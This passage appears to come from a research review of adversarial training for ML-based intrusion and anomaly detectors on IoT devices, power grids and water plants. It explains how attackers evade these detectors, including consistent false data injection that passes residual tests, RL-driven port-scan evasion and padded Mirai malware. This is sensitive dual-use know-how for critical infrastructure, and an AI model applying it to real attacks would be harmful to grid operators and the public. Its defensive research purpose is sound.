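These results conflict with a statement by Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, that adversarial training loses much of its effect when weights are reduced from 32 to 8 bits. They cite earlier work for this and report no measurement of their own. *David and Goliath* (2024), which tested ten attacks and six defences on three networks for microcontroller tasks, found that the robustness gained in training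 persists after quantisation. The two measured results agree and are the better evidence. But *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* cites a study in which the effect varied with the number of bits, so a result for 8 bits may not hold for 4.

Attacks on quantised models can run into gradient masking, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Rehman and Shafique (2026) dealt with this in *AERIAL* by simulating the rounding in a form that lets gradients through. They tested networks that read brain signals and had not been adversarially trained. A small network, EEGNet, scored 22–24% under PGD whether they left it alone, pruned half its weights or quantised it in either of two ways, so compression alone was no defence. Attacks computed on the full-precision network also worked almost as well on the 8-bit one. An attacker who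 has the original model can therefore prepare an attack on a powerful computer and use it on the device.

Pruning can badly damage a detector even when no one is trying to evade it. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) pruned a small network that sorts IoT traffic into 34 classes. Removing 80% of the weights from every layer lowered accuracy by 16 points and halved macro-F1, from 0.542 to 0.271. Pruning left only 38 of the first layer's 192 weights, and nearly half of that layer's 64 filters lost all their inputs. The detector still flagged attacks, but it mislabelled many of them and raised about twice as many false alarms. Leaving the first layer unpruned reduced the loss in macro-F1 to 0.013 and added little to the pruned detector's size. Biswas didn't use adversarial training, but a robust detector with the same layers would lose the same connections.

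Hardware faults that corrupt a model's weights are another risk on cheap devices. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models are more sensitive to these faults than ordinary models are.

### Training again on the device

*Sequential submodular feature-sample selection for lightweight and update-efficient IoT intrusion detection* argues that an IoT detector must take few resources to update as well as to run. Updating takes much more memory than classifying. Biswas's detector has 29,730 parameters, or 119 KB at 32 bits each. Training also needs a gradient for each parameter, and the popular Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each. Together these take 476 KB, before counting each layer's intermediate results. An ESP32, a common microcontroller, has 520 KB of built-in memory. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) identifies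 Adam's running averages as a bottleneck on small devices. It also shows that simply storing them in fewer bits fails when data differ between devices, because small values lose their precision.

Adversarial training adds little to the memory needed for training, since PGD can discard the results of each step before starting the next. In Pan and Yao's tests, FGSM and PGD training both peaked at about 1.4 GB. Some faster methods use more memory, and one needed 3.7 GB.

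Compression also makes retraining harder. In the linear example, an update that changes a weight by 0.001 is rounded away because the 8-bit step is 0.017. A device that trains its own model therefore usually has to keep a full-precision copy, which uses much of the memory that quantisation saved.

Devices can also train a detector together, each using its own data and sending only model updates to a server. *Reliable Federated TinyML Deployment for IoT Security* (2026) trained an intrusion detector this way. Compression made the model 12 times smaller and cut its delay on ESP32-class hardware by 74.5%. Better coordination of the learning rate raised attack recall from 46.7% to 93.9%. These results don't measure how well the detector would resist evasion.

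The benefit of retraining depends on the model. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* describes adversarial training as a reactive measure, in which engineers retrain models on attacks they have already seen. Deep networks generally recovered in the studies it covers, but in one study retraining recovered only about 6% of performance for a random forest and 11% for a single decision tree. Tree models are popular on small devices because they need little computing power.

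Savva and colleagues avoid retraining by cleaning each input before the model receives it. A diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, adds noise to the input and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's alteration. Their version is over 85% smaller than the standard one and runs up to 60 times faster on hardware including the Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots and drones. Accuracy under a strong adaptive attack rose from 55.7% with the standard version to 74.3%. The device must clean every input, whereas adversarial training adds no computation once training is over.

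### Malware in the power trace

A device's power consumption can reveal malware that doesn't show up in its network traffic. In *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection*, Zargarzadeh and Islam (2026) recorded the battery current of five Android phones in three states: idle, running an ordinary IoT service, and infected with Mirai, malware that has taken over large numbers of IoT devices since 2016. When Mirai searches for new devices to infect, the current spikes at regular intervals. They trained six neural networks to recognise the three states from 150 successive measurements taken over 150 milliseconds. The trained models ran on a Raspberry Pi 4B.

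An attacker can try to evade the detectors by adding pointless instructions to the search routine, which blur the spikes but slow the search. Zargarzadeh and Islam wrote four such variants and ran them on the phones, so these alterations are physically feasible, unlike most altered flow records. They counted an attack as successful if the detector classified the modified malware as one of the two harmless states. For adversarial training, they added traces from all four variants to the training data and retrained each model. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four variants, with the range in brackets.

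| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary traces | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64% | 90% (83–96%) | 8% (2–23%) |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 91% | 63% (51–77%) | 23% (15–34%) |
| Temporal convolutional network | 95% | 63% (60–68%) | 27% (14–37%) |
| Two-directional LSTM with convolutions | 96% | 68% (50–77%) | 23% (5–43%) |
| Convolutional network with attention | 72% | 49% (42–62%) | 26% (10–37%) |
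| LSTM autoencoder | 65% | 82% (76–89%) | 5% (0.4–14%) |

Attack success, averaged over all models and variants, fell from 69% to 18%. Adding noise to the traces during use, a defence that needs no retraining, reduced it only to 61% and made the autoencoder worse.

All four test variants were also used in training, so the study shows that the detectors can learn to recognise those four, but not how they would handle a new one. Training on three variants and testing on the fourth would have given some idea. Zargarzadeh and Islam also did not write new variants to evade the retrained detectors, which an attacker could easily do with Mirai's public source code.

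The largest improvements, in the plain LSTM and the autoencoder, are the least convincing. Before retraining, these two models classified only about two-thirds of ordinary traces correctly, so they probably missed much of the unmodified Mirai too. After retraining, they caught almost all of the disguised malware. However, the added traces made Mirai a larger share of the training data, and a model can reach 0% attack success by labelling everything as Mirai. The study reports no accuracy or false alarm rate for the retrained models, so they might simply be labelling more traces of every kind as Mirai. Among the three detectors that started with accuracy above 90%, attack success after retraining still averaged 23–27%.

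### A port scanner that learns

In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors against port scans, using live traffic on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The smallest, a 53 KB feedforward network, processed 24 flows per second, while the largest, a 14.5 MB XGBoost model, processed 11. At that speed, the XGBoost model takes about a minute and a half to process an ordinary scan of 1,000 ports.

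The attacker was a reinforcement-learning agent that chose each probe's type, payload size and preceding delay from 1,250 combinations. It received a reward, minus a deduction for waiting, when the detector classified the probe as normal, and a penalty when the detector detected a scan. In each run it sent 10,000 probes while the detector stayed fixed.

North and colleagues tested three settings that differed in how many of the detector's 154 input features the agent could see. They call these black-box, grey-box and white-box, but the agent never had the model's parameters, so all three are black-box attacks in the usual sense. The table gives the share of probes that the detector classified as normal near the end of training, averaged over three runs.

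| Detector | Ordinary scan detected | Evasion, no features visible | Evasion, 20 visible | Evasion, all 154 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8% | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional network | 98.0% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Feedforward network | 91.1% | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

When the agent could see every feature, it scored 14 points higher against the convolutional network and almost the same against the feedforward one. Against XGBoost, it scored 16 points lower with every feature visible and 31 points lower with 20 visible, although those three runs ranged from 38% to 84%.

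Showing an attacker more features can't weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can always ignore them. These losses evidently arose because the learning algorithm struggled to use 154 numbers within 10,000 probes. An even simpler learner, which ignored the features and tracked only the average reward of each combination, evaded XGBoost 97.4% of the time in a single run. It needed only the detector's verdicts to find one combination that worked almost every time.

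Hiding the features therefore offers little protection if the attacker can see the detector's verdicts, as the agent in this experiment did after every probe. North and colleagues say that their setup best fits an attacker who can probe the system for a long time or practise on a similar one. Practice on a different model may not be enough. Agents trained against XGBoost evaded the convolutional network with 97–100% of their probes, but one trained against the feedforward network evaded XGBoost with only 0.4% of its probes.

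Some of the evasion in the table was also useless to an attacker, because the reward depended only on the detector's output and not on whether the scan worked. When the agent could see features of the XGBoost detector, it came to prefer a type of probe called SYN-ACK. In the runs where North and colleagues logged the replies, all 5,940 SYN-ACK probes drew the same response whether the port was open or closed, so the attacker learned nothing about the ports.

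North and colleagues propose adversarial training and periodic retraining as future work but tested neither. Collecting the adversarial examples would mean sending real probes over a live network, rather than running extra passes through a model as PGD does. At the 0.58-second delay that the agent favoured against two of the detectors, 10,000 probes take over an hour and a half. Testing a retrained detector would also require a new attacker. Training would have to reward the agent for finding open ports, or the detector would use part of its small capacity learning to recognise probes that no competent attacker would send.

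## False data in the power grid

The meters in a power grid all measure parts of one electrical network, so the laws of physics relate their readings, and the control centre can check whether they agree. This check catches crude forgeries but misses forged readings that agree with each other. A learned detector may still catch those, and adversarial training can make the detector harder to evade, provided its input contains some trace of the forgery.

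### How a control centre estimates the state

A grid's lines meet at nodes called buses, where power enters or leaves. The voltage at each bus oscillates, and the oscillation at one bus runs slightly ahead of the oscillation at another. This lead is an angle, and it largely determines how much power flows between them. In a common simplification, the DC model, the flow from bus i to bus j is

flow = (xᵢ − xⱼ) / reactance

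where xᵢ is the angle at bus i and the reactance is a property of the line. Together, the angles make up the grid's state. Most meters measure flows instead of angles, so software has to work out the state from their readings, a task known as state estimation. The model for all the meters together is

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the readings, x the angles and e the measurement noise. The matrix H has one row per meter and depends on the grid's layout and reactances. There are normally more meters than unknown angles, so no state fits all the noisy readings exactly. The software computes the best fit by weighted least squares:

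x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to accurate meters. The size of the remaining mismatch, or residual, is ‖z − Hx̂‖. If it exceeds a threshold, the software treats the readings as bad data.

In a simple example, three buses are joined in a triangle by lines that each have a reactance of 1. One bus is the reference, with an angle of zero, and the other two have angles x₁ and x₂. Meters on the three lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If the true state is (0.5, 0.3) and there is no noise, the readings are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Any two readings are enough to find the state, and the third can be used to check it.

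If an attacker adds 0.1 to the first reading, the readings become (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and no longer agree, because 0.6 − 0.3 is not 0.2. With equal weights, least squares spreads the mismatch evenly and estimates the state as (0.567, 0.333), which leaves each reading 0.033 away from its estimated value. The residual rises from zero to 0.033 × √3, or about 0.058.

If the attacker adds 0.1 to the third reading as well, the readings become (0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and agree with each other. The software estimates the state as (0.6, 0.3), with a residual of zero, and the control centre overestimates the flow on the third line by 50%.

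### Why consistent false data passes the test

The second forgery, (0.1, 0, 0.1), equals Hc for c = (0.1, 0). Any forgery of the form a = Hc has the same effect. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old one. The result dates from 2009, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, take it as their starting point. They also repeat the condition under which such a forgery always exists. With m readings and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can construct one. In the triangle that is two meters, so any pair will do. An attacker who can choose the meters may need fewer than this on a large grid, because changing the angle at one bus affects only the meters nearby.

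Control centres often use the full AC model, in which the readings are a nonlinear function h(x) of the grid's state x. The equivalent forgery adds h(x + c) − h(x) to the readings, which shifts the estimated state by c. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, used it to shift the estimate of one voltage angle by 4° on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid. The test statistic averaged 43.6 both with and without the attack. A forgery designed with the simpler DC model didn't automatically pass the AC test. The alarms stopped only when the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout.

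Replacing the residual test with a learned version doesn't necessarily help. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the limit applies to any detector that only measures how far the readings lie from physically consistent values, including autoencoders and other detectors based on reconstruction error. The attacker doesn't need to know H, because past readings reveal much of how the meters relate to each other.

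### Possible states and normal states

A detector can do better if it learns which states are normal, since a grid never enters most of the physically possible states. Suppose demand at the two buses in the triangle rises and falls together, so that x₂ is always about 0.6 times x₁. The true state (0.5, 0.3) fits this pattern, but the forged state (0.6, 0.3) does not. A neural network can learn such patterns from raw readings. Li and colleagues trained one on simulated readings from 186 meters on the 118-bus test grid, half of them with consistent false data added. It classified 98.9% of test records correctly.

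The attacker can respond by forging readings that match a normal state. Adding (0.1, 0.06, 0.04) to the triangle's readings moves the estimate to (0.6, 0.36), which fits the pattern. The forged readings are then identical to the true readings at a busier hour. A detector that receives one set of readings at a time can't flag the forgery without also flagging those true readings, so training can't help. But the attacker now has to control all three meters and can no longer choose the error freely.

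Many attacks fall between these two cases. The forged state is slightly unusual, and the attacker searches for a version that the detector misses. Adversarial training could be useful against these attacks.

### Adversarial training on unrestricted alterations

Hoque and colleagues first tested adversarial training on a public dataset that pairs electrical measurements with network traffic from the same half-second windows. A random forest used 22 electrical and 12 network features to classify 1,529 windows as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack, such as false data injection and ransomware.

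The attacker could shift each feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation. The researchers computed PGD examples on a small neural network and transferred them to the forest, while the adaptive attack queried the forest directly. As a defence, they retrained the forest on altered windows. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The undefended forest scored 0.96 on unaltered windows.

| Attack | Features altered | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
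|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Electrical | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| PGD (transfer) | Electrical | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive | Electrical | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive | Electrical and network | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training helped against every attack. It recovered about half of the performance lost to the adaptive attack on electrical features, but only a third when the attacker could also alter network features. PGD harmed the undefended forest no more than random search did, so a test with PGD alone would have missed much of the forest's weakness.

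These scores are probably inflated by the random split behind the starting figure of 0.96, which can put neighbouring windows in both the training and the test data. When Hoque and colleagues trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, the undefended forest averaged 0.88. Each kind of attack also comes from a single recording, so the forest may partly have learned to recognise recordings, as the detectors on the Tello drone may have learned to recognise flights.

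The scores are pessimistic in another respect. The dataset doesn't include the grid's layout, so the altered measurements didn't have to be consistent with each other. Many of these changes would be impossible for an attacker on a real grid, and Hoque and colleagues treat the results as worst cases.

### Training on feasible attacks

For a more realistic test, they simulated the 14-bus grid and let the attacker choose only the offset c. The program computed the forged readings as z + Hc, so every attempt passed the residual test. An evolution strategy searched for offsets that fooled a random forest. It generated random variations of an offset, kept the one the forest rated least suspicious, and repeated this for eight generations, making the variations smaller each time.

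Macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a test with equal numbers of normal and attacked records, a detector that labels everything normal also scores 0.33, so almost every attack must have got through. However, the search had an upper limit on the offset but apparently no lower one, so some of these evasions may have been too small to do any harm.

A second version of the attack rules this out by setting a fixed, substantial error in one target angle and letting the search adjust the rest. It also leaves some lines without meters, which gives the attacker more freedom. The forest's macro-F1 was 0.89 on ordinary test data, but its recall fell to 0.26 under this attack. Hoque and colleagues then added feasible attacks to the training data, including evasions the search had found. Recall rose to 0.53, but macro-F1 on ordinary data fell to 0.84.

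The retrained forest still missed nearly half of the attacks, and it performed worse than before retraining when nobody was trying to evade it. Hoque and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran a new search against the retrained forest or reused the old evasions. If they reused them, a new search would probably lower the recall further. They report that training on feasible attacks worked better than training on alterations that ignore physics, but they give no figure for the latter.

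Li and colleagues used the stricter form of adversarial training, generating new adversarial examples for every batch. Their attack resembles PGD but projects each step onto the set of consistent forgeries instead of a box of size ε. The table gives the share of attacks detected on the 118-bus grid, with ranges over three step sizes.

| Meters the attacker controls | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, adversarial training |
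|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 5.9–15.0% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

The gain was small in the first case and large in the other three. The hardened network did worst against the attacker with the fewest meters, which is strange because extra meters only give an attacker more options. Each row may be based on a single random selection of meters, in which case the differences could reflect which meters the attacker had rather than how many.

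Adversarial training made evasion rarer, but the attacks that still succeeded involved more false data. With 90 meters, the false data in a successful attack had a total size of 166 to 178 before training and 231 to 1,496 afterwards. Simple limits on plausible readings might catch errors that large, but the test didn't include such limits.

Adversarial training increased the training time from 10 seconds to about 650, and overall accuracy on unaltered data was 96.5%. Li and colleagues consider the method impractical for large grids because of the extra time. Eleven minutes seems acceptable for a control centre's server that retrains the model only occasionally, though a larger grid with more data would take longer.

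In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) trained detectors on examples from FGSM and the Carlini & Wagner attack, then attacked the detectors with full access to their parameters. On three test grids, the detectors caught none of the adversarial false data.

The difference probably comes from how the attacker searched for forgeries. Chen and colleagues ran up to 1,000 steps per forgery and set no limit on the size of the alteration, while Li and colleagues stopped after a set number of steps. As in the DroNet tests, a search with no fixed limit will nearly always succeed, so a detection rate of zero doesn't show whether adversarial training forced the attacker to weaken the forgery. Chen and colleagues measured this weakening for their own defence but not for the adversarially trained detectors.

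### What each layer of data reveals

Even a perfect training method needs inputs that differ between normal operation and attack. Hoque and colleagues first tested this on real traffic in IEC-104, a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. Their detector received only network features, such as the number and type of messages. It caught 98% of the attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages, but only 11% of those that changed a reported value, with false alarms in 2.4% of two-minute windows. The changed value is in the message body, while the detector's features came from the headers.

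They then simulated three kinds of attack on the 14-bus grid. A structural attack disturbs the traffic but leaves the measurements consistent. A naive forgery changes readings without regard to H, while a consistent forgery changes them by Hc. The table gives recall for detectors with three different inputs. Each detector was set to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal records.

| Input | Structural attack | Naive forgery | Consistent forgery | Measured false-alarm rate |
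|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.062 |

The detector had a recall of 0.06 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06, so it flagged forged records no more often than normal ones. Combining the two inputs made no difference because neither contained any trace of a consistent forgery.

This may seem to contradict the earlier tests, in which a forest on the same 14-bus grid reached a macro-F1 of about 0.95 on consistent forgeries when nobody adapted them to evade it. That forest received the raw measurements. The residuals are what is left after the estimator subtracts everything a state can explain:

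z − Hx̂ = (I − P)z = (I − P)e

where P = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW. The state x cancels out because PH = H, and so does any forgery Hc. In the triangle, the residuals depend only on z₁ − z₂ − z₃. That is zero for the true readings (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and for the forged ones (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), so a detector that receives only residuals can't separate them. The raw readings still show that the state has moved to an unusual place.

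A consistent forgery cannot be detected from residuals, but it may be detectable from raw readings or the estimated state. If a detector misses consistent forgeries, an engineer should check whether it receives only residuals before trying to improve its training.

### Slow ramps

A defender can also look for attacks in how the estimates change over time. Hoque and colleagues compared two ways to do this on the full AC model, neither of which is trained on attacks. The trend test predicts the next estimate of an angle from its recent level and slope, and flags an attack when the accumulated prediction errors cross a threshold. It detects a sudden jump in the angle almost at once. But if the attacker adds 0.02° at every step, the test's estimate of the slope adjusts to include this drift, and the errors shrink back to the level of the noise.

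The normal-state test measures how far the estimated state is from the states that occur in normal operation. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which normal states vary most. On the 14-bus grid, six directions were enough to describe normal variation in 27 quantities. In the triangle there is one such direction, the line x₂ = 0.6 · x₁, and the forged state (0.6, 0.3) is about 0.05 away from it. The test ignores change over time, so that distance is the same whether the attacker reaches the forged state in one step or in a hundred.

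The table gives the share of ramps that each test detected, out of 50 at each speed.

| Ramp per step | 14-bus, trend test | 14-bus, normal-state test | 118-bus, trend test | 118-bus, normal-state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05° | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.02° | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

On the smaller grid, the normal-state test detected every ramp. On the larger grid, it missed about half of the slowest ramps. It did much better than the trend test, however, and raised fewer false alarms (1.1% against 6.7%). A combined test detected 40% of the slowest ramps, fewer than the normal-state test alone.

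The slowest ramps also did the least harm. Each simulated stream on the 118-bus grid had only 40 steps, so at 0.02° per step the error couldn't exceed 0.8°. On the 14-bus grid the slowest ramp ended at about 0.46°, just above the 0.36° at which the normal-state test starts to react. Hoque and colleagues haven't calculated this threshold for the larger grid. If it is higher there, the test missed the slow attacks because their errors were still small, and it would catch the same ramp if it continued for longer. The attacker's best option would then be to stop just below the threshold.

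An attacker could also change many angles together so that the state stays among the normal ones, like (0.6, 0.36) in the triangle. Having to keep the state normal considerably limits the attacker's choices. If the attacker changes a single angle on the 14-bus grid, on average 88% of the change (measured by its squared size) lies outside the normal directions. But Hoque and colleagues didn't simulate an attacker who coordinates many buses, and their normal states come from an artificial pattern of demand. Real demand varies with weather, holidays and outages, so the range of normal states may be wider and give the attacker more options.

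### Random padding and noisy copies

Some defences use randomness to make the detector harder to predict. Li and colleagues proposed random input padding, which inserts the readings at a random position in a longer list and fills the rest with zeros. With 186 readings and a list of 195 numbers, there are ten possible positions. In the ideal case for the defender, a forgery prepared for one position would fail nine times in ten. Padding improved detection in every case they tested, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from 98.9% to about 96%.

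In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) replaced the zeros with random values that resemble less important readings. The table shows the share of adversarial forgeries detected on four test grids.

| Defence | 14-bus | 30-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Padding with zeros | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
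| Padding with realistic values | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Padding with realistic values worked no better overall than padding with zeros. Padding did much better than adversarial training, but the comparison favours padding because the attacker knew the model and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Li and colleagues had already pointed out the obvious one, computing a forgery that works for several paddings at once. Du and colleagues used a similar approach for their roof patches.

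Riya and colleagues also sketch a proof that padding breaks the attacker's consistency condition. They represent the padding as extra columns in H, but a forgery Hc is still consistent with the larger matrix because the extra columns can have a weight of zero. The argument therefore doesn't explain the good results. A simpler explanation is that the attacker computed the forgeries for a different input.

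Another random defence is randomised smoothing, which here takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. In Hoque and colleagues' tests on the paired dataset, it raised macro-F1 under the adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80, almost as much as adversarial training did. But it also raised false alarms on 9.1% of normal windows. At two windows per second, that is about 11 a minute, far too many for a control room.

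Smoothing has one advantage over the other defences, which is that it can come with a guarantee. In a two-class problem, if a share p of all possible noisy copies votes for the winning class and the noise has standard deviation σ, no alteration smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.10, as in these tests, and 99% of the vote, the limit is 0.23. An attacker who moves 22 electrical features by 0.1 each makes an alteration of size 0.47. Even such a clear vote would therefore guarantee nothing against the full attack. More noise would extend the guarantee but probably cause still more false alarms.

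### Changing the grid

An attacker must know H to forge consistent data, so the operator can use a moving-target defence, which changes H and makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. To do this, the operator changes the settings of devices that adjust the reactance of some transmission lines every few hours.

If the operator lowers the reactance of the third line in the triangle from 1 to 0.83, that line's meter reads 1.2 · (x₁ − x₂). The old forgery (0.1, 0, 0.1) is no longer consistent, because the third reading would have to rise by 0.12, not 0.1. But the residual rises by only about 0.010, compared with 0.058 for the crude forgery, so ordinary measurement noise could hide the change.

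Chen and colleagues found the same problem on larger grids. With small changes to the reactances, the residual test caught only 2–9% of adversarial forgeries. Large changes raised the detection rate to over 99% on the 14-bus grid but increased the grid's operating cost by 1.6%, because the settings that confuse an attacker aren't the cheapest for delivering power.

The operator therefore also varies the detector. It makes ten copies of a trained network, changes each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, and retrains each on slightly different attacks. Some of the copies also undergo adversarial training. The ten networks vote, and the operator replaces them all before an attacker has time to study them. The table shows the results on the 14-bus grid.

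| Defence | Adversarially trained networks | Forgeries detected | Preparation time | Extra operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks | 6 | 94.2% | 3,832 s | none |
| Residual test, large reactance changes | none | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Ten networks, moderate reactance changes | 0 | over 99% | 1,092 s | 0.96% |
| Ten networks, small reactance changes | 1 | over 99% | 1,551 s | 0.1% |

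The last combination seems to offer the best trade-off. With one adversarially trained network, the defence could use much smaller reactance changes than with none, so adversarial training helped here even though it failed completely as the only defence. Each adversarially trained network adds about 460 seconds of preparation on this grid.

But the attacker in these tests knew only the original network and the original H, while the attacker who defeated the adversarially trained detectors knew their current parameters. Secrecy therefore explains part of the gap between zero and 99%, and the defence works only as long as the new settings and networks remain secret. An insider, or an intruder already in the control centre's computers, could attack the current versions. Predictable changes would also weaken the defence. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized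 Diffusion* (2026) points out that most schemes select one fixed set of reactances for each operating condition, which an adaptive attacker could exploit.

### Attackers who learn the grid from its data

Moving-target defences rely on the assumption that attackers with partial or outdated knowledge can be detected. One experiment by Hoque and colleagues supports this. They varied how much of the forged data an attacker could make consistent, and found that attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they changed many readings and got some of the relationships between them wrong.

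Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. Their attacker doesn't know the grid's layout, reactances or detectors, and controls between 10% and 100% of the sensors on a 300-bus grid with sensors at only 87 buses. The attacker uses past readings from the controlled sensors to estimate how power flows change with voltages and angles. The GAN's generator then produces false readings that roughly follow these relationships and resemble normal operation.

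On average, 84% of the forged records evaded each of ten learned detectors, and 83% passed a standard residual test. Each detector was set to raise false alarms on about 5% of normal records, so detecting 16% of the forgeries is only slightly better than chance. The errors at individual buses added up to 22% of total demand, but overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so the total looked almost right.

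All ten detectors had trained on labelled examples of this attack and seven others. This wasn't adversarial training in the strict sense, since nobody computed the examples to fool the detectors. The result still shows that training on an attack may not be enough to detect it, even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector.

Adding checks of electrical consistency to the detector's input helped much more against simpler attacks than against the learned forgeries. An iterative gradient attack evaded a graph network, which models the connections between buses, 90% of the time without the checks. It evaded the same kind of network only 12% of the time with them. The best detector used the checks and still missed 74% of the learned forgeries.

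Islam and colleagues kept the reactances fixed, and their attacker learned from about eight months of hourly readings. If the operator changed the reactances every few hours, those readings would come from many versions of H, and the learned relationships would be less accurate. Small changes might still not stop the attack, because it already succeeds with approximate relationships. Neither study tests an attacker that learns from readings on a grid whose reactances change.

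## Water treatment and other industrial plants

Pipes, tanks and pumps link the readings in a water plant much as electrical laws link the meters in a grid. Most of the experiments use SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore that purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages. It records data from 25 sensors and 26 actuators (valves and pumps) every second. The public dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks, such as forging a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow. A sister testbed, WADI (Water Distribution), supplies water to consumer tanks.

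### A detector that learns normal operation

A plant has months of normal records and few or no recorded attacks, so its anomaly detector usually learns only what normal operation looks like. The detector that Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, built for SWaT uses an LSTM to predict the next set of readings from the previous 12 seconds. It then adds up the prediction errors for each sensor:

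Hₜ = max(0, Hₜ₋₁ + dₜ − c)

Here dₜ is the predicted value minus the reported one, and c is a small allowance for ordinary error. A matching sum tracks errors in the other direction. If c is 0.05 and the error is 0.15 every second, the sum grows by 0.10 a second and reaches a limit of 2 after 20 seconds. An error that stays below 0.05 never increases the sum. Other plant detectors use reconstruction error, as some of the drone detectors did.

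Such a detector depends on the quality of its record of normal operation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tested eleven SWaT detectors with contaminated training data and found that those that performed well after clean training were not necessarily robust to contamination. The alarm limits can also depend on attack data. Jia and colleagues set theirs by comparing the error sums with labelled attacks, apparently the same ones they used for testing, which probably inflates the detector's starting accuracy.

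### Adversarial training without attack labels

With no attack class to learn, adversarial training can still harden the predictor itself. The program alters a normal window of readings w so as to spoil the prediction, and trains the model to predict the true next reading x anyway:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of ‖f(w + δ) − x‖² ]

Suppose a tank's level is 500 mm and an attacker reports 520. The attacker also alters the preceding readings, so that an ordinary model predicts 515. The error is 5, below an alarm limit of 10. A hardened model might predict 503, and the error of 17 would trigger the alarm. A detector that reconstructs its input needs to be trained to turn altered readings back into the original ones, so that the alteration shows up as error. Training it to reproduce the altered readings would teach it to accept them. A hardened model may also predict normal operation less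 accurately, and the operator would then have to raise the alarm limit to avoid false alarms.

Another option is to keep the model unchanged and adjust the alarm limits to better resist attacks. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) did this for a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements. They trained models on normal operation to predict each of five critical sensors from the plant's other readings. Their attacker knows everything about the detectors, can forge readings from a limited number of sensors, and looks for the largest change to a critical reading that keeps every prediction error below its limit. The defender computes this attack, lowers the limit for the sensor it distorts most, and raises the limit for the sensor it distorts least to keep the total number of false alarms about the same. The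 defender then recomputes the attack.

This method has the same min-max form as adversarial training and needs no recorded attacks. It considerably reduced the worst hidden distortion without increasing total false alarms, which started at about one an hour. The test covered only linear predictors. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately but tended to allow larger hidden distortions, often much larger.

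### What the pipes rule out

*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a physical limit on attacks. One meter measures the flow in a pipe, and two more measure the flow in branches downstream. All the water that reaches the branch meters has already passed the first one, so the first must read more than the other two together. If an attacker alters the readings in a way that breaks this rule, a simple check removes the record before it reaches a learned model.

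Suppose three meters read 9.5, 5 and 4, the first must be at least the sum of the other two, and the attacker can change each reading by up to 1. FGSM moves every reading by the full budget, so it can produce eight combinations of ups and downs, four of which break the rule. If the first reading must instead equal the sum of the others, and the meters read 9, 5 and 4, all eight combinations break the rule, because a change of 1 in the first reading can't match a combined change of −2, 0 or 2 in the others. In general, each independent equality removes one dimension from the perturbation set, while an inequality only cuts off part of it.

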